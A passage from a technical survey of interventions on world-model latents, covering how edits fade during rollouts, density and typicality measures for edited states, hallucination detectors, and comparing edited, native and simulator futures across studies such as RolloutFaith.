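With λ = 0.8, 33% of the difference remains after five steps, 11% after ten and 3.5% after the 15 steps of a typical Dreamer rollout. An experimenter who looked only at the end of the rollout would see almost no trace of even a perfect edit.

In an appendix, Yao and colleagues derive when this kind of fading occurs. For a small edit, each step multiplies the difference by a Jacobian, the matrix that describes how sensitive each coordinate of the next state is to each coordinate of the current one. If every Jacobian along the rollout scales any difference by at most some λ below 1, the effect of a small edit shrinks at least as fast as λᵏ. A trained network may not meet this condition, because its Jacobians can shrink some directions, stretch others and rotate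 the difference. An effect may then persist, grow or change sign. The derivation also assumes smooth dynamics, so it doesn't cover a z that jumps from one class to another.

The difference an edit introduces can also move from the edited coordinates to others instead of disappearing, as happens with Liu and Chen's low-rank velocity edits (see the section on checking the rollout).

Fading means that the edited rollout gets closer to the unedited one, while pull-back means that it gets closer to natural states. Suppose the second coordinate is 0 in all natural states, and at each step the dynamics preserve the first coordinate and multiply the second by 0.8. If an edit moves the state from (0, 0) to (2, 1), ten steps later it is at (2, 0.11). Pull-back has removed most of the unnatural part and left the intended change of 2 in the first coordinate intact. But if a first coordinate of 2 was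 rare in training, the dynamics might pull that back to 0 too, erasing the intended change.

### Innocent causes of fading

Sometimes an edit fades because the environment itself converges. Two pendulums with friction, released from different heights, both end up hanging still, and an accurate world model should predict this. If friction removes 10% of the difference between them at each step, 35% remains after ten steps. An experimenter can measure this decay by running a simulator twice from the same saved state, with the edited variable changed in one run. *Do-JEPA* (2026) uses a similar procedure to measure the effects of actions, saving a simulator's full state, including its random-number generator, and running it twice with the same noise but different actions.

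The agent's policy can also correct the change. If an edit makes the pole on a cart lean further, a good actor will push the cart to right it, and the difference will soon vanish, as it would in reality. Imposing a fixed sequence of actions prevents this, but actions chosen for an upright pole may not suit a leaning one. Berger and colleagues took some of their unusual states from rollouts with replayed actions because the actions gradually stop matching the states there. The edit is therefore worth running both ways. If it fades only when the actor chooses the actions, the actor is probably responsible.

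Finally, a new observation can overwrite the edit, so the test needs a rollout without new frames. When Berger and colleagues let new frames update the latent after an unusual start, the error in the predicted body position was high at first and then fell.

### The native counterfactual as a baseline

Even with fixed actions and no new frames, an edit may fade because the model handles the altered situation badly, whether or not an edit produced it. The right baseline is therefore a rollout from the native counterfactual, the latent that the encoder produces from the altered situation. The experimenter runs the edited and baseline rollouts with the same actions and random noise, and measures how far each departs from the unedited rollout.

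Suppose that after ten steps, 35% of the original difference remains in the simulator, 20% in the native rollout and 11% in the edited rollout. The fall to 35% comes from the physics. The further fall to 20% comes from a fault in the model that would affect any version of this situation. Only the fall from 20% to 11% is specific to the edit. If the native rollout had also ended at 11%, the edit would have lasted as well as the model's own encoding, and a better edit of the same kind would probably not have helped. If we assumed that the difference should not fade at all, we would wrongly attribute the whole loss to the edit.

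Liu and Chen required a version of this comparison to pass before they judged their edits. They ran one rollout from the unedited state, one from the native counterfactual, and one from the unedited state plus the full difference between those two states. The third rollout should match the second if the editing procedure works. All 18 tests passed on three newly trained models. Among tests of the first two kinds of rollout, the lowest share of cases meeting the criteria was 92.2%, above the required 80%.

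Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, compared a world model's predictions with the real environment. The interventions changed actions rather than latents, but they show how learned dynamics can affect a difference between trajectories. From the same starting states, Vakalis applied different pushes to the joints of Cheetah, a simulated running robot, then used a linear probe to read its speed five steps later, both from the latents of real frames and from the latents the model predicted.

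The results differed between two kinds of world model. In five versions of PreJEPA, which predicts the features of a frozen image encoder, the effects shrank towards zero. The probe explained about 39% of the variance in the real effects when it read real frames, but at most 6.4% when it read predicted latents. The predicted states also moved towards the training data, but the results did not meet the full criterion Vakalis had set in advance for an attractor.

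In three versions of LeWorldModel, the effects on speed were 1.7 to 2.6 times too large and almost unrelated to the real ones, so predicting no effect would have been more accurate. But the overall change in the latent pointed in nearly the right direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89. A difference can therefore persist through a rollout, and even grow, while the part that matters becomes wrong, and measuring only the size of the difference would not reveal this.

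### Unusual starts in Dreamer-style models

Berger and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of pull-back in recurrent state-space models. They trained two versions, one with a Gaussian z of 30 numbers and one with a categorical z of 32 variables with 32 classes each. They trained each version on four control tasks, with five random seeds per task. One task was swinging up a pole on a cart, and the other three were making different simulated robots run or hop.

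For each trained model, they collected 50-step rollouts from 1,000 random initial states. From these, they chose the ten most ordinary and the ten most unusual states as starting points, based on how closely their ensemble of five predictors agreed. They then ran ten new rollouts from each starting point, with the actor choosing the actions.

To see where the rollouts went, they projected the latent states from the best run on each task onto two dimensions and drew arrows for the average movement at each point. Rollouts from unusual starts joined the main streams of arrows, in regions that training had covered well. For comparison, they tested an ensemble that predicts the robot's physical state without a learned latent, and its predictions from an unusual start became unstable.

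Berger and colleagues call these plots observations rather than definitive findings. The caution is justified because two states can overlap in a two-dimensional plot and still be far apart in the full latent space. The actor may also have contributed to the convergence. A policy trained to make a robot run will tend to bring it back to a running gait from an odd position, so some convergence would occur even with perfect dynamics.

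The measurements of physical error are stronger evidence. Berger and colleagues trained an extra decoder to read the body's position from the latent, and compared that position with the one in a simulator that executed the same actions from the same physical state. The error grew during rollouts from both ordinary and unusual starts. The ensemble's disagreement stayed low after ordinary starts. After unusual starts it began high but quickly fell to the same level, even as the predictions got worse.

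Some of this fall was likely anyway, because states chosen for extreme disagreement tend to be followed by less extreme ones. But the same effect should have raised disagreement after the ordinary starts, which the authors chose for their low disagreement, and disagreement stayed low there. So pull-back remains a plausible explanation. The growth in error also occurred after ordinary starts, so it is not by itself evidence of pull-back.

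The models also systematically overestimated rewards in rollouts without new frames, although their predictions were accurate when new frames kept correcting the latent. Berger and colleagues suggest that the familiar regions coincide with good performance, since a trained agent performs well much of the time. An edit that should harm the agent could then appear harmless because the rollout drifts back to successful play.

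*Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) reports that models can earn high rewards even when their latent rollouts become inaccurate within a few steps, so an agent's good performance doesn't rule out such errors. The policy and value networks may be compensating for errors in the dynamics.

It is less clear how far the study by Berger and colleagues applies to edits. The models reached even the unusual starting states without edits, and their dynamics might respond differently to an edited state that is more unusual. The study also measured error over the whole body, so it doesn't show how fast a change to one variable would fade.

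It does show that a rollout can become both ordinary and wrong. If an edited state looks normal again after ten steps, that is weak evidence that the edit was sound. This also limits what density scores along a rollout can prove. Disagreement is sometimes informative, however. In Vakalis's PreJEPA models, it ranked errors fairly well when actions came from a trained policy (a rank correlation of 0.68) but not when they were random (0.03).

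### How long a correction lasts

Yao and colleagues tested edits directly in *RolloutFaith*. They used DIAMOND, DreamerV3 and STORM on Cartpole, CoinRun and the tile-based survival game Crafter. The test set contained 229 moments from 133 episodes or levels, and they ran each moment with three random seeds. They had planned to use Breakout instead of CoinRun, but a detector found no ball in any of DreamerV3's 1,992 predicted frames, so the frames could not have shown what happened to an edited ball.

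Each test had four steps:

1. The model read a series of real frames.
2. It predicted four frames by itself, so its predictions could begin to drift.
3. The experimenters made one edit while the model produced the next frame.
4. The model predicted eight more frames without further edits.

The main edit was a reference patch, which replaced an activation with the one computed from the real frame. It tested whether a good correction at that point in the network could last. In DreamerV3 and STORM, the patch replaced the probabilities for z and left the recipient's h or transformer history unchanged. Unlike a counterfactual edit, which deliberately departs from the truth, the patch corrects a prediction towards it, using information an ordinary editor wouldn't have.

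Yao and colleagues scored each frame from 0 to 100 against the real one, using the overlap of the cart and pole in Cartpole and the accuracy of the tiles or terrain in the other tasks. The immediate gain is the edited score minus the unedited score on the edited frame. The sustained gain is the average of that difference over the next eight frames. The table gives both gains for the reference patch, along with its gain on the eighth frame. It also gives the sustained gain of the best of ten fitted editors, which had to infer the correction. All gains are in percentage points and are comparable only within a task.

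| Model and task | Patch: immediate gain | Patch: sustained gain | Patch: gain at step 8 | Best fitted editor: sustained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND, Crafter | 15.23 | 10.76 | 8.02 | 0.31 |
| DIAMOND, Cartpole | 5.97 | 9.01 | 12.71 | 0.32 |
| DIAMOND, CoinRun | 7.62 | 4.14 | 1.47 | 2.25 |
| DreamerV3, Crafter | 2.71 | 1.24 | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| DreamerV3, Cartpole | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 3.22 |
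| DreamerV3, CoinRun | 1.06 | 1.20 | 1.18 | 0.38 |
| STORM, Crafter | 8.32 | 3.62 | 1.97 | 2.06 |
| STORM, Cartpole | 12.05 | 8.90 | 8.09 | 0.66 |
| STORM, CoinRun | 6.17 | 3.35 | 2.65 | 0.44 |

The patch produced a sustained gain in all nine cases and beat the best fitted editor in eight. When Yao and colleagues lengthened the scoring window from one frame to eight, the patch's average gain fell steadily in all three Crafter cases and in the CoinRun cases for DIAMOND and STORM. It rose in all three Cartpole cases.

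This pattern varies more with the task than with the model, so the environment may explain part of it. In Crafter and CoinRun, the view moves with the character, so corrected terrain can be out of view within a few steps. In Cartpole, a small error in the pole's motion can grow, so an early correction would matter more later. *RolloutFaith* doesn't measure how fast a difference would fade in the real environment, so it can't separate the environment's effect from pull-back.

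The earlier STORM example in CoinRun shows why the edited rollout needs to be compared with the unedited one. Over eight steps, terrain accuracy fell from 96.4% to 70.0% with the edit and from 72.2% to 61.3% without it. The gain from the edit fell from 24.3 points to 8.7, or 36% of its initial value, which is a factor of about 0.88 per step. Yao and colleagues chose this example because the decline was easy to see, so it doesn't represent the average case.

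### Why the fitted editors did worse

The ten fitted editors received a description of the current real frame but not the activation it produces. They included average corrections, directions from probes, a low-rank editor based on Liu and Chen's, and LoReFT, a method developed for language models that learns a small subspace and rewrites the activation within it. Most had little lasting effect, and many of the estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

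Some edits were too small and others pointed in the wrong direction. Yao and colleagues told these faults apart by rescaling the reference patch to the size of the fitted edit. For LoReFT on DIAMOND in Crafter, this reduced the patch's sustained gain from 10.76 to 0.48, close to LoReFT's 0.18, so size was the main problem. On STORM in Cartpole, the rescaled patch gained 10.02 and LoReFT gained 0.59, so the learned direction was wrong.

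The manifold editor tests the idea that edits should stay close to natural states. It linked natural activations from the training events to their near neighbours, then moved the recipient along the shortest path through this network towards an activation with suitable content. Its sustained gains ranged from −2.94 on DIAMOND to 0.60 on DreamerV3, both in Cartpole, so following natural activations did not ensure a lasting benefit. But the editor had only 15 to 36 training events per task, too few to trace a curved surface, and a denser set might give better results.

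The fitted editors also transferred poorly to new episodes and levels. In 68 of the 90 combinations of editor, model and task, sustained gain was lower on the test set than on the validation set, and in 25 it went from positive to negative. The manifold editor's sustained gain on DIAMOND in Cartpole, for example, fell from 3.83 to −2.94. Yao and colleagues had chosen each editor's settings by its validation score, so some decline was likely. But in three cases they examined more closely, an edit along the reference direction still helped on the test set, while an edit of the same size along the fitted direction did harm.

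LoReFT on DreamerV3 in Cartpole was the only case where a fitted editor beat the patch, but it had probably learned to correct a common error in DreamerV3's Cartpole predictions, whatever change the experimenter requested. When Yao and colleagues asked each editor, as a control, to leave the content of the predicted frame unchanged, LoReFT still gained 3.22 points, the same as with the real request. A lasting improvement in the score therefore does not by itself show that an edit's intended content has lasted.

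### Which part of the state carries the edit

To find out how an edit reaches later frames, Yao and colleagues let the model take one step after the edit, then restored one or both parts of its state to their values from the unedited rollout. If restoring one part removed the gain, that part had been carrying it. They continued these rollouts to 24 steps and averaged the gain over steps 9 to 24. Restoring both parts recovered the unedited future exactly, as expected.

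The table shows the results for the reference patch in Cartpole. "Current part" means the newest frame in DIAMOND and the sampled z in DreamerV3 and STORM. "Memory" means the three earlier frames in DIAMOND, h in DreamerV3 and the transformer cache in STORM.

| Model | Gain with nothing restored | Gain after restoring the current part | Gain after restoring memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND | 12.88 | −1.20 | 11.97 |
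| DreamerV3 | 1.22 | 1.09 | 0.12 |
| STORM | 5.54 | 2.44 | 2.74 |

In DIAMOND, the newest frame carried the effect of the edit. In DreamerV3, the edit entered through z but persisted through h, and in STORM both routes mattered. The DreamerV3 result partly follows from the architecture, because an edit to one z can affect the next z only through h. If the edit barely changes the next h, it will soon be lost, however accurate the edited z was.

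Restoration creates a hybrid state, which risks the same mismatch as joining a new z to an old h. The gain might disappear because the parts don't match, even if the restored part carried nothing useful. To check this, Yao and colleagues made random edits of the same size and restored the same parts. They did this for two edits, the patch and a second version of LoReFT, on DreamerV3 in Cartpole and on STORM in Cartpole and Crafter.

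Restoring h on DreamerV3 removed 4.68 points of this LoReFT's gain but only 0.05 points of a random edit's gain. On STORM in Cartpole, both parts of the state also mattered clearly more for the patch than for a random edit. But only five of the 12 comparisons gave a difference distinguishable from zero. The control is also fairly weak, because random edits produced little gain for restoration to remove. DIAMOND had no such control.

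Yao and colleagues therefore describe their results as evidence of which parts an effect depends on, and don't claim a complete causal account. In their analysis, the losses from restoring each part can be separated cleanly only when the differences are small. When the differences are larger, the two parts can interact, and that interaction may include effects of an unnatural mixture.

### Training an edit to last

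Delayed LoReFT, the second version of LoReFT, was an attempt to make edits last longer. It learns to improve the four frames after the edited one, rather than the edited frame itself as ordinary LoReFT does. Training runs the frozen world model forward and adjusts the edit according to the errors in the model's predictions.

The delayed version beat the ordinary one in three of nine cases on the edited frame, five over the next eight frames, and six over steps 17 to 24. Its clearest success was on DIAMOND in Cartpole, where it raised the sustained gain from 0.32 to 3.24, still well below the reference patch's 9.01. On DIAMOND in CoinRun, it lowered the edited frame's score by 8.67 points and turned a sustained gain of 0.39 into a loss of 1.17.

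The training objective rewards any change that makes later frames more accurate, even if it is unrelated to the requested content. In the Cartpole success on DIAMOND, a request to change nothing again produced the same sustained gain, 3.24 points, as the actual request.

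## Measuring distance and density along the rollout

Readouts can show whether an edited variable keeps its new value during a rollout, but not whether the whole latent state still resembles one the model would reach by itself. Testing that requires a score for how unusual each state is and a range of scores from unedited states for comparison.

### Six measures and what they miss

In the table, s is a latent state with m coordinates, a is the action, and D is the Mahalanobis distance defined earlier.

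| Measure | Formula | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | (1/k) Σᵢ ‖s − nᵢ‖, over the k nearest natural states nᵢ | A stored set of natural states |
| Scaled Mahalanobis distance | D(s) / √m | The mean and covariance of natural states |
| Local-PCA residual | ‖(I − BBᵀ)(s − n̄)‖, where n̄ is the neighbours' average and the columns of B are the main directions in which they vary | A stored set, and a new calculation of B for each state |
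| Log-likelihood | log p(s) | A trained density model |
| Disagreement | (1/(K − 1)) Σⱼ ‖fⱼ(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖², where f̄ is the average prediction | K networks trained to predict the next step |
| Prior-posterior gap | Σ q(z \| h, x) ln[q(z \| h, x) / p(z \| h)], summed over values of z | A real frame x |

Nearest-neighbour distance requires no assumption about the shape of the natural states, but it can take a lot of memory and computation. Storing 100,000 latents of 1,536 numbers each takes about 600 megabytes, and scoring one state against them takes about 150 million multiplications. The distance also weights every coordinate equally, including those with no effect on the model's predictions.

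Dividing the Mahalanobis distance D by √m puts natural states near 1 regardless of how many dimensions the latent has. But an extreme value in one coordinate may barely change the distance. Suppose a latent has 200 independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1, and an edit moves one of them from 0 to 5. D rises from about 14.1 to 15.0, which is well within the natural range, although a value of 5 is extremely rare for a single coordinate. Checking each coordinate separately as well would catch such an edit.

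Mahalanobis distance also requires an invertible covariance matrix, which Dreamer's z doesn't have. The entries of each categorical variable always sum to one, so natural states never vary in some directions. A common fix is to add a small constant to the matrix's diagonal. *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.mahalanobis_distance*, from the LM-Polygraph library for language models, lists constants from 10⁻¹⁵ to 0.1. If an edit moves the state by 1 in a direction with no natural variation, D is about 3 with the largest constant and about 32 million with the smallest. It is safer to remove such directions before calculating D and report any movement along them separately.

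The local-PCA residual detects movement off the surface that natural states occupy, but not movement along it. If natural states fill the segment from 0 to 1 on a straight line, a state at 5 on the same line has a residual of zero. Nearest-neighbour distance would detect that this state is far from the natural ones, so the two measures work well together.

A density model can represent curves and separate clusters if it fits them well. A normalizing flow is a density model that passes a simple distribution through an invertible network. *Topology-Matching Normalizing Flows for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Robot Learning* (Feng, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes problems that arise when the simple distribution and the data have different topologies. A flow can stretch a single cloud of points but can't cut it in two, so it leaves a bridge of density between separate clusters. An edit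 that lands on this bridge may wrongly appear on-distribution. Feng and colleagues instead start from a more flexible distribution that depends on the class of the data.

Disagreement between predictors takes little compute to measure, but networks trained on the same data can make the same wrong prediction. In Berger and colleagues' rollouts, for example, disagreement fell after unusual starts while the physical error grew.

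The prior-posterior gap compares the model's forecast with what a new frame shows. DreamerV3 already computes this gap during training. *Dreaming the Unseen* (2026) uses a similar discrepancy between imagined and observed latents to detect when a robot has left familiar conditions, although its simulated experiments bypassed this detector. After an edit, the next real frame still shows the unedited world, so a large gap is expected even if the edit is perfect, and the measure is useful only if a simulator can supply frames of the altered situation. Random events in ordinary play, such as an enemy choosing one of two doors, also produce a gap.

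### Density and typicality

In many dimensions, the state with the highest density is not the most natural one. Suppose natural states follow a standard normal distribution with 200 coordinates. Density is highest at the centre, but a state's squared distance from the centre is the sum of 200 squared coordinates, each of which averages 1, so natural states lie about √200 ≈ 14.1 from the centre, give or take 0.7.

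The log-density at a point x is a constant minus ‖x‖²/2, so it is about 100 nats higher at the mean than at a typical natural point. Yet the mean resembles none of the natural points, and fewer than one in a billion of them lie within a distance of 10 from it. Almost no points fall near the mean, despite the high density there, because the region has so little volume.

A state is typical if its log-density is close to the values that natural states usually have. This gives a two-sided score:

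T(s) = |log p(s) − μ| / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of log p over natural states. In the example, σ is about 10 nats, so the state at the distribution's mean has a T of about 10 and clearly fails. The same state would score best on a one-sided test that rejected only low densities.

Nearest-neighbour distance has the same fault. Two random natural points are about 20 apart, but the mean is only about 14.1 from each, so the mean seems better connected to the natural states than they are to each other. This matters for mean ablation and for any edit that averages states, because even the average of two independent natural points lies only about 10 from the mean.

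Categorical latents have a similar problem. Suppose that for each of the 32 variables, Dreamer's dynamics predictor gives the most likely class a probability of 90% and spreads the remaining 10% evenly over the other 31. Setting every variable to its most likely class gives the most probable z, with a log-probability of −3.4 nats. Ordinary draws average −21.4 nats, because about three variables usually take a less likely class. Only 3.4% of draws have all 32 variables in their most likely class.

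A typical density doesn't make a state natural either. A point with one coordinate at 14.1 and the other 199 at zero has a T close to zero, but no natural point looks like it. Checking each coordinate separately would catch this case.

The same arithmetic rules out fixed cut-offs, such as the default Mahalanobis distance of 2 in *reward-lens*. The paper gives no correction for dimension, and the two reward models it studies have 4,096-dimensional activations. If natural activations followed the fitted Gaussian, their typical distance would be 64, so the default cut-off would flag practically all of them.

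This also undermines the library's next step, which labels a flagged patch "pernicious" if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference in reward between two answers, and "harmless" if the effect is smaller. If every patch is flagged, these labels depend only on the size of the effect. A run's reliability score is 1 minus the share of components with pernicious patches, so it would fall just because many components had large effects.

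### Comparing each step with natural rollouts

Even a well-chosen limit for one moment may be wrong for another, because unedited rollouts change as they get longer. *DREAMSTEER* (2026) reports that a world model's latent prediction error grew gradually with rollout length. The experimenter should therefore compare an edited state at step 8 with natural rollouts at step 8:

1. Reserve whole episodes of ordinary play that weren't used to fit the measures. Reserving scattered frames isn't enough, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.
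2. From each reserved episode, run an unedited rollout with as much real context as the edited one will have and with actions chosen in the same way.
3. Score the states at every step, and record the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles for each step. These form the natural band.
4. Run the edited and unedited rollouts from the same starting point with the same actions and random noise, and score both. If a native counterfactual is available, score its rollout too.
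5. Score h and z together and apart.

The limits are more reliable when more rollouts are reserved. With 1,000 reserved rollouts, 25 lie beyond each limit, but with 40, each limit depends on only one or two.

Repeated testing also produces false alarms. A 15-step rollout has 16 scores, including the starting state. If the scores were independent, 56% of natural rollouts would leave a 95% band at least once. Scores within a rollout are correlated, so the real share is probably lower. The experimenter can avoid guessing this share by widening the bands until 95% of the reserved rollouts stay inside at every step.

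These bands describe the model's usual rollouts, which may be inaccurate. If all its rollouts have drifted by step 15, an edited rollout can drift just as far and stay within the band. Also comparing the rollout states with posterior states, which the model has corrected using real frames, would show this shared drift.

Scoring h and z separately can miss a mismatch between them. The joint log-likelihood splits into two terms:

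log p(h, z) = log p(h) + log p(z | h)

In the earlier Pong edit, only the second term is unusual. Dreamer's dynamics predictor already provides this term, so no extra density model is needed. Euclidean distance on the combined vector could easily miss the problem, because changing one variable's class moves z by only √2 ≈ 1.4, no matter how unlikely the new class is.

The second term is most useful at the moment of the edit. From the next step on, the model draws each z from its own predictor given the current h, so the pair will usually look well matched even if h has become unusual. The score for h is therefore more informative during the rollout.

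### Four patterns in an invented example

The scores below are invented. They are scaled Mahalanobis distances for a latent of 192 numbers, and an asterisk marks a score outside the natural band.

| Rollout | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 4 | Step 8 | Step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural band | 0.90–1.10 | 0.90–1.12 | 0.90–1.14 | 0.90–1.18 | 0.89–1.24 | 0.88–1.32 |
| Unedited | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.09 | 1.13 |
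| Stays typical | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.12 |
| Starts odd and returns | 1.62* | 1.41* | 1.25* | 1.10 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| Drifts away | 1.14* | 1.22* | 1.33* | 1.55* | 1.93* | 2.60* |
| Starts typical and leaves later | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.41* | 1.88* |

If the edited rollout stays typical, the edit caused no departure large enough for this measure to detect. An edit that changes nothing would also leave the rollout typical. The experimenter still needs to check that the target variable changed and that the model processed the state normally. Distances at the edited site have been poor at detecting wrong mechanisms in language models, as the section on normal computation explains. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) also got poor results in preliminary experiments on language models, where it used a version of Mahalanobis distance to detect answers that came from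 faulty heuristics.

A rollout that starts off-distribution and then returns is the most ambiguous, because pull-back can remove an unnatural detail, the edit itself, or both. Suppose the edit lowered the encoded ball by 2 standard deviations. If the ball is still 1.8 standard deviations lower than in the unedited rollout at step 15, and the native counterfactual shows a similar difference, the model has probably recovered. If the difference is only 0.1 but the native counterfactual still shows 1.8, the model has lost the edit. The distance scores could be identical in both cases.

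A rollout can also return to familiar states through a plainly wrong prediction. In an example from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), a world model imagines a robot entering a failure region. Once the scenario is out of distribution, the imagined robot teleports to a safe state. A density score would improve at that point even though the prediction had failed.

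When the rollout drifts away, there is little reason to trust its later predictions, because the model is moving further from its training data. Drift doesn't prove that the edit was badly made, since the native counterfactual may drift in the same way if the altered situation is new to the model. If the native counterfactual stays within the band, the edit is the more likely cause.

A rollout may leave the band late for several reasons. The edit may have introduced a fault too small for the first score to detect, which the dynamics then amplified. In Dreamer, for example, z and h can conflict while both look ordinary at first, and the conflict then disturbs the next h. The departure may also be legitimate, for example if the agent misses the lowered ball and the game enters a situation that is rare in ordinary play. The native counterfactual also helps tell these cases apart, because it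 should leave the band at about the same time if the situation itself is unusual.

### Detectors built for world models

In *MEND*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) built a detector for hallucinations in DINO-WM, a world model that predicts the features of a frozen image encoder. Each latent has 196 tokens, one per image patch, with 384 numbers per token. The team added noise to the true next latent in real transitions and trained a separate network to estimate the score, given the current latent. The score is the gradient of the log-density and points towards more plausible next states. A long score vector at a predicted latent suggests that the latent is far from anything the environment could produce next.

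They tested the detector on the model's own predictions in two navigation tasks, and counted a prediction as wrong if its error was above the median. Their main metric, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

| Task | MEND | Simple Gaussian | Correction's effect on latent error |
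|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.801 | 0.648 | −6.4% |
| PointMaze | 0.691 | 0.631 | −3.0% |

MEND did better than the Gaussian in both tasks, but this Gaussian is a weak baseline because it ignored correlations between coordinates. In PointMaze, MEND still ranked about three in ten pairs incorrectly.

It was better at finding which parts of a latent were wrong. Late in a rollout, the fifth of the tokens with the most suspicious scores contained over 80% of the error. Scoring each image patch separately can therefore reveal a local fault that an average over the whole latent would hide.

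The last column of the table shows the results of moving predictions along the score. The gains were small because the method can't correct an error that leads to another valid state, such as a wrong but reachable position in a maze. Correcting only the first step of a rollout had no lasting benefit. In Wall, correcting every step reduced the error by 8.2% at the first step and 3.5% at the ninth.

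Alrasheed and colleagues didn't test their method on edited states. It checks whether one state can follow another, so it should flag even a perfect edit that moves a ball across the screen in a single step. Checking the transitions after the edit is a fairer test, although they start from an edited state unlike those in the detector's training data.

In *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (AAAI 2026), Liu, Peng and colleagues used disagreement among five small networks to filter the rollouts from which a DreamerV3 agent learns. They trained each network to predict the encoder's embedding of the next frame. For each step of the rollout, they kept a running mean and standard deviation of the disagreement, and flagged any state more than two standard deviations above the mean. They discarded a rollout if at least 25% of its states were flagged, which means at least four states in a 15-step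 rollout.

Liu and colleagues found that disagreement rose with rollout length in all four of their benchmarks, and that separate statistics for each step worked better than pooled ones. This supports horizon-matched bands. In a driving simulator, the full method's average reward was 476, compared with 375 for DreamerV3. Some of that gain came from a bonus for exploring uncertain situations, but filtering alone also beat DreamerV3. They judged the filter by how well the agent performed, which doesn't show what share of the discarded rollouts were wrong. They also didn't test edited states, and their one-sided threshold can't flag a state for unusually low disagreement.

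Density models similar to the Generative Latent Prior for language models are also starting to appear for world-model latents. In *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Gupta and Lee (2026) trained a score network on DreamerV3 latents with 512 numbers for h and 1,024 for z. A discrete z has no ordinary density, so they smoothed the latents with Gaussian noise. They combined the score with a second network's estimate of how the latent moves, and used the result as a rough proxy for the change in log-density along a rollout. When the proxy fell below a threshold, the agent stopped relying on the predicted rewards and used its own estimate of future reward.

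On a simulated running task, this rule kept an average of 6.35 of the 14 imagined steps late in training, and the agent's average return was 831.6. Without the score network's contribution, the rule never cut a rollout short, and the return was 797.8. There is less evidence that the proxy identifies which rollouts are bad. When Gupta and Lee swapped the cut-off points between rollouts, the learning curves of the swapped and matched versions crossed during training, although the matched version finished higher.

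The proxy is poorly suited to checking an edit because it starts at zero for every rollout, so a very strange starting state gets the same initial value as an ordinary one. Gupta and Lee also stress that low density, falling density and prediction error are different.

A more direct approach is to build the density into the world model. *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) combines an invertible encoder with a predictor that outputs a probability distribution over the next latent, so the model could score an edited rollout without a separate density network. In a test where the same action could have two outcomes, samples from the model included both. The experiments covered prediction and planning but not edits.

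An experimenter could test each of these detectors on edits of known quality before relying on it. In a simulator, native counterfactuals would provide the good examples, and latents that combine z from one situation with h from another would provide the bad ones. Random noise would be a poor test for a detector like MEND, because it is trained to recognise that kind of damage.

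## Checking the rollout against the intended future

An edited rollout can look natural at every step and still show the wrong future. When an experimenter edits the latent to lower the ball in Pong, the rollout should show what a lower ball would do. Measures of typicality cannot confirm this, so the experimenter needs the correct future for comparison. If the edited rollout differs from the correct future, they also need to know whether the edit or the world model caused the error.

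### Three futures from the same moment

The simulator, the native counterfactual and the edited state served earlier to measure how fast an edit fades. The futures that follow from them under the same actions can also separate a bad edit from a bad model:

- S, the simulator's future after the change
- N, the native future: the model's rollout from the native counterfactual
- E, the edited future: the model's rollout from the edited state

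Let e(A, B) be the distance between two futures, such as the root-mean-square difference in the objects' positions. Then

e(E, S) ≤ e(E, N) + e(N, S)

Here e(N, S) is the error the model makes without any edit, and e(E, N) is the difference the edit introduces. Someone who measured only e(E, S) couldn't tell which was large.

| Does N match S? | Does E match S? | Does E match N? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
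| Yes | Yes | Yes | The edit works, provided that control edits fail |
| Yes | No | No | The edit is at fault |
| No | No | Yes | The model is at fault, and the edit reproduces the model's own mistake |
| No | No | No | The model is at fault, and the edit fails to reproduce its native prediction |
| No | Yes | No | The edit makes up for an error in the model, or matches by luck |

An edit that reproduces the model's mistake can still help explain an agent. Dreamer's actor learns from the model's rollouts, so reproducing a wrong prediction may show what the actor learned from, but it can't show what would happen in the real game.

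An edited future is more suspicious if it matches the simulator when the native future doesn't. The encoder may have misread the altered frame, and a direct edit could avoid that error. But the edit may also correct a persistent error in the model regardless of the requested change, as LoReFT did for DreamerV3 in Cartpole. Running the edit with no change requested would show whether this is happening.

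"Match" also needs a tolerance. If the tolerance is too strict, even a good model will fail, because a tiny difference in position can decide whether two objects collide. The experimenter can find a reasonable tolerance by running the simulator from two almost identical states and seeing how quickly they diverge. If the environment is random, the experimenter needs to run each future many times and compare the distributions.

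If the tolerance is too loose, the unedited rollout will pass as well. A simple safeguard is to include the unedited rollout, U, and calculate

G = 1 − e(E, S) / e(U, S)

G is 1 for a perfect edit, 0 for an edit that achieves nothing, and negative for a harmful edit.

### One patch in a world of two discs

Liu and Chen made the three-way comparison in a very simple world, where two discs move around a square arena, bounce off the walls and sometimes collide. The model receives noisy positions and velocities instead of images, and its latent state has 192 numbers, 64 for each disc and 64 shared.

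At the eighth frame, Liu and Chen requested a change of 0.066, 0.132 or 0.264 in one velocity component of one disc, in either direction. These changes are about 0.2 to 0.9 of the velocity's normal standard deviation. After this single edit, the model predicted the next 12 steps by itself. The models in this main test had already trained on trajectories with such changes, as well as on unaltered ones.

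The patch comes from a short calculation:

1. For each of 1,024 fitting cases, subtract the unedited latent from the native counterfactual: δᵢ = sᵢ′ − sᵢ.
2. Stack these differences as the rows of a matrix D and factor it by singular value decomposition, D = LΣVᵀ. The first r columns of V are the r directions that capture the most squared length of the differences. They form the matrix U_r, and r is the rank of the patch.
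3. Find each difference's coordinates along those directions: cᵢ = U_rᵀδᵢ.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts cᵢ from 12 numbers: the requested changes to the four velocity components, and the discs' eight current positions and velocities.
5. For a new case, use the regression to predict ĉ, and set the patched state to s* = s + U_rĉ.

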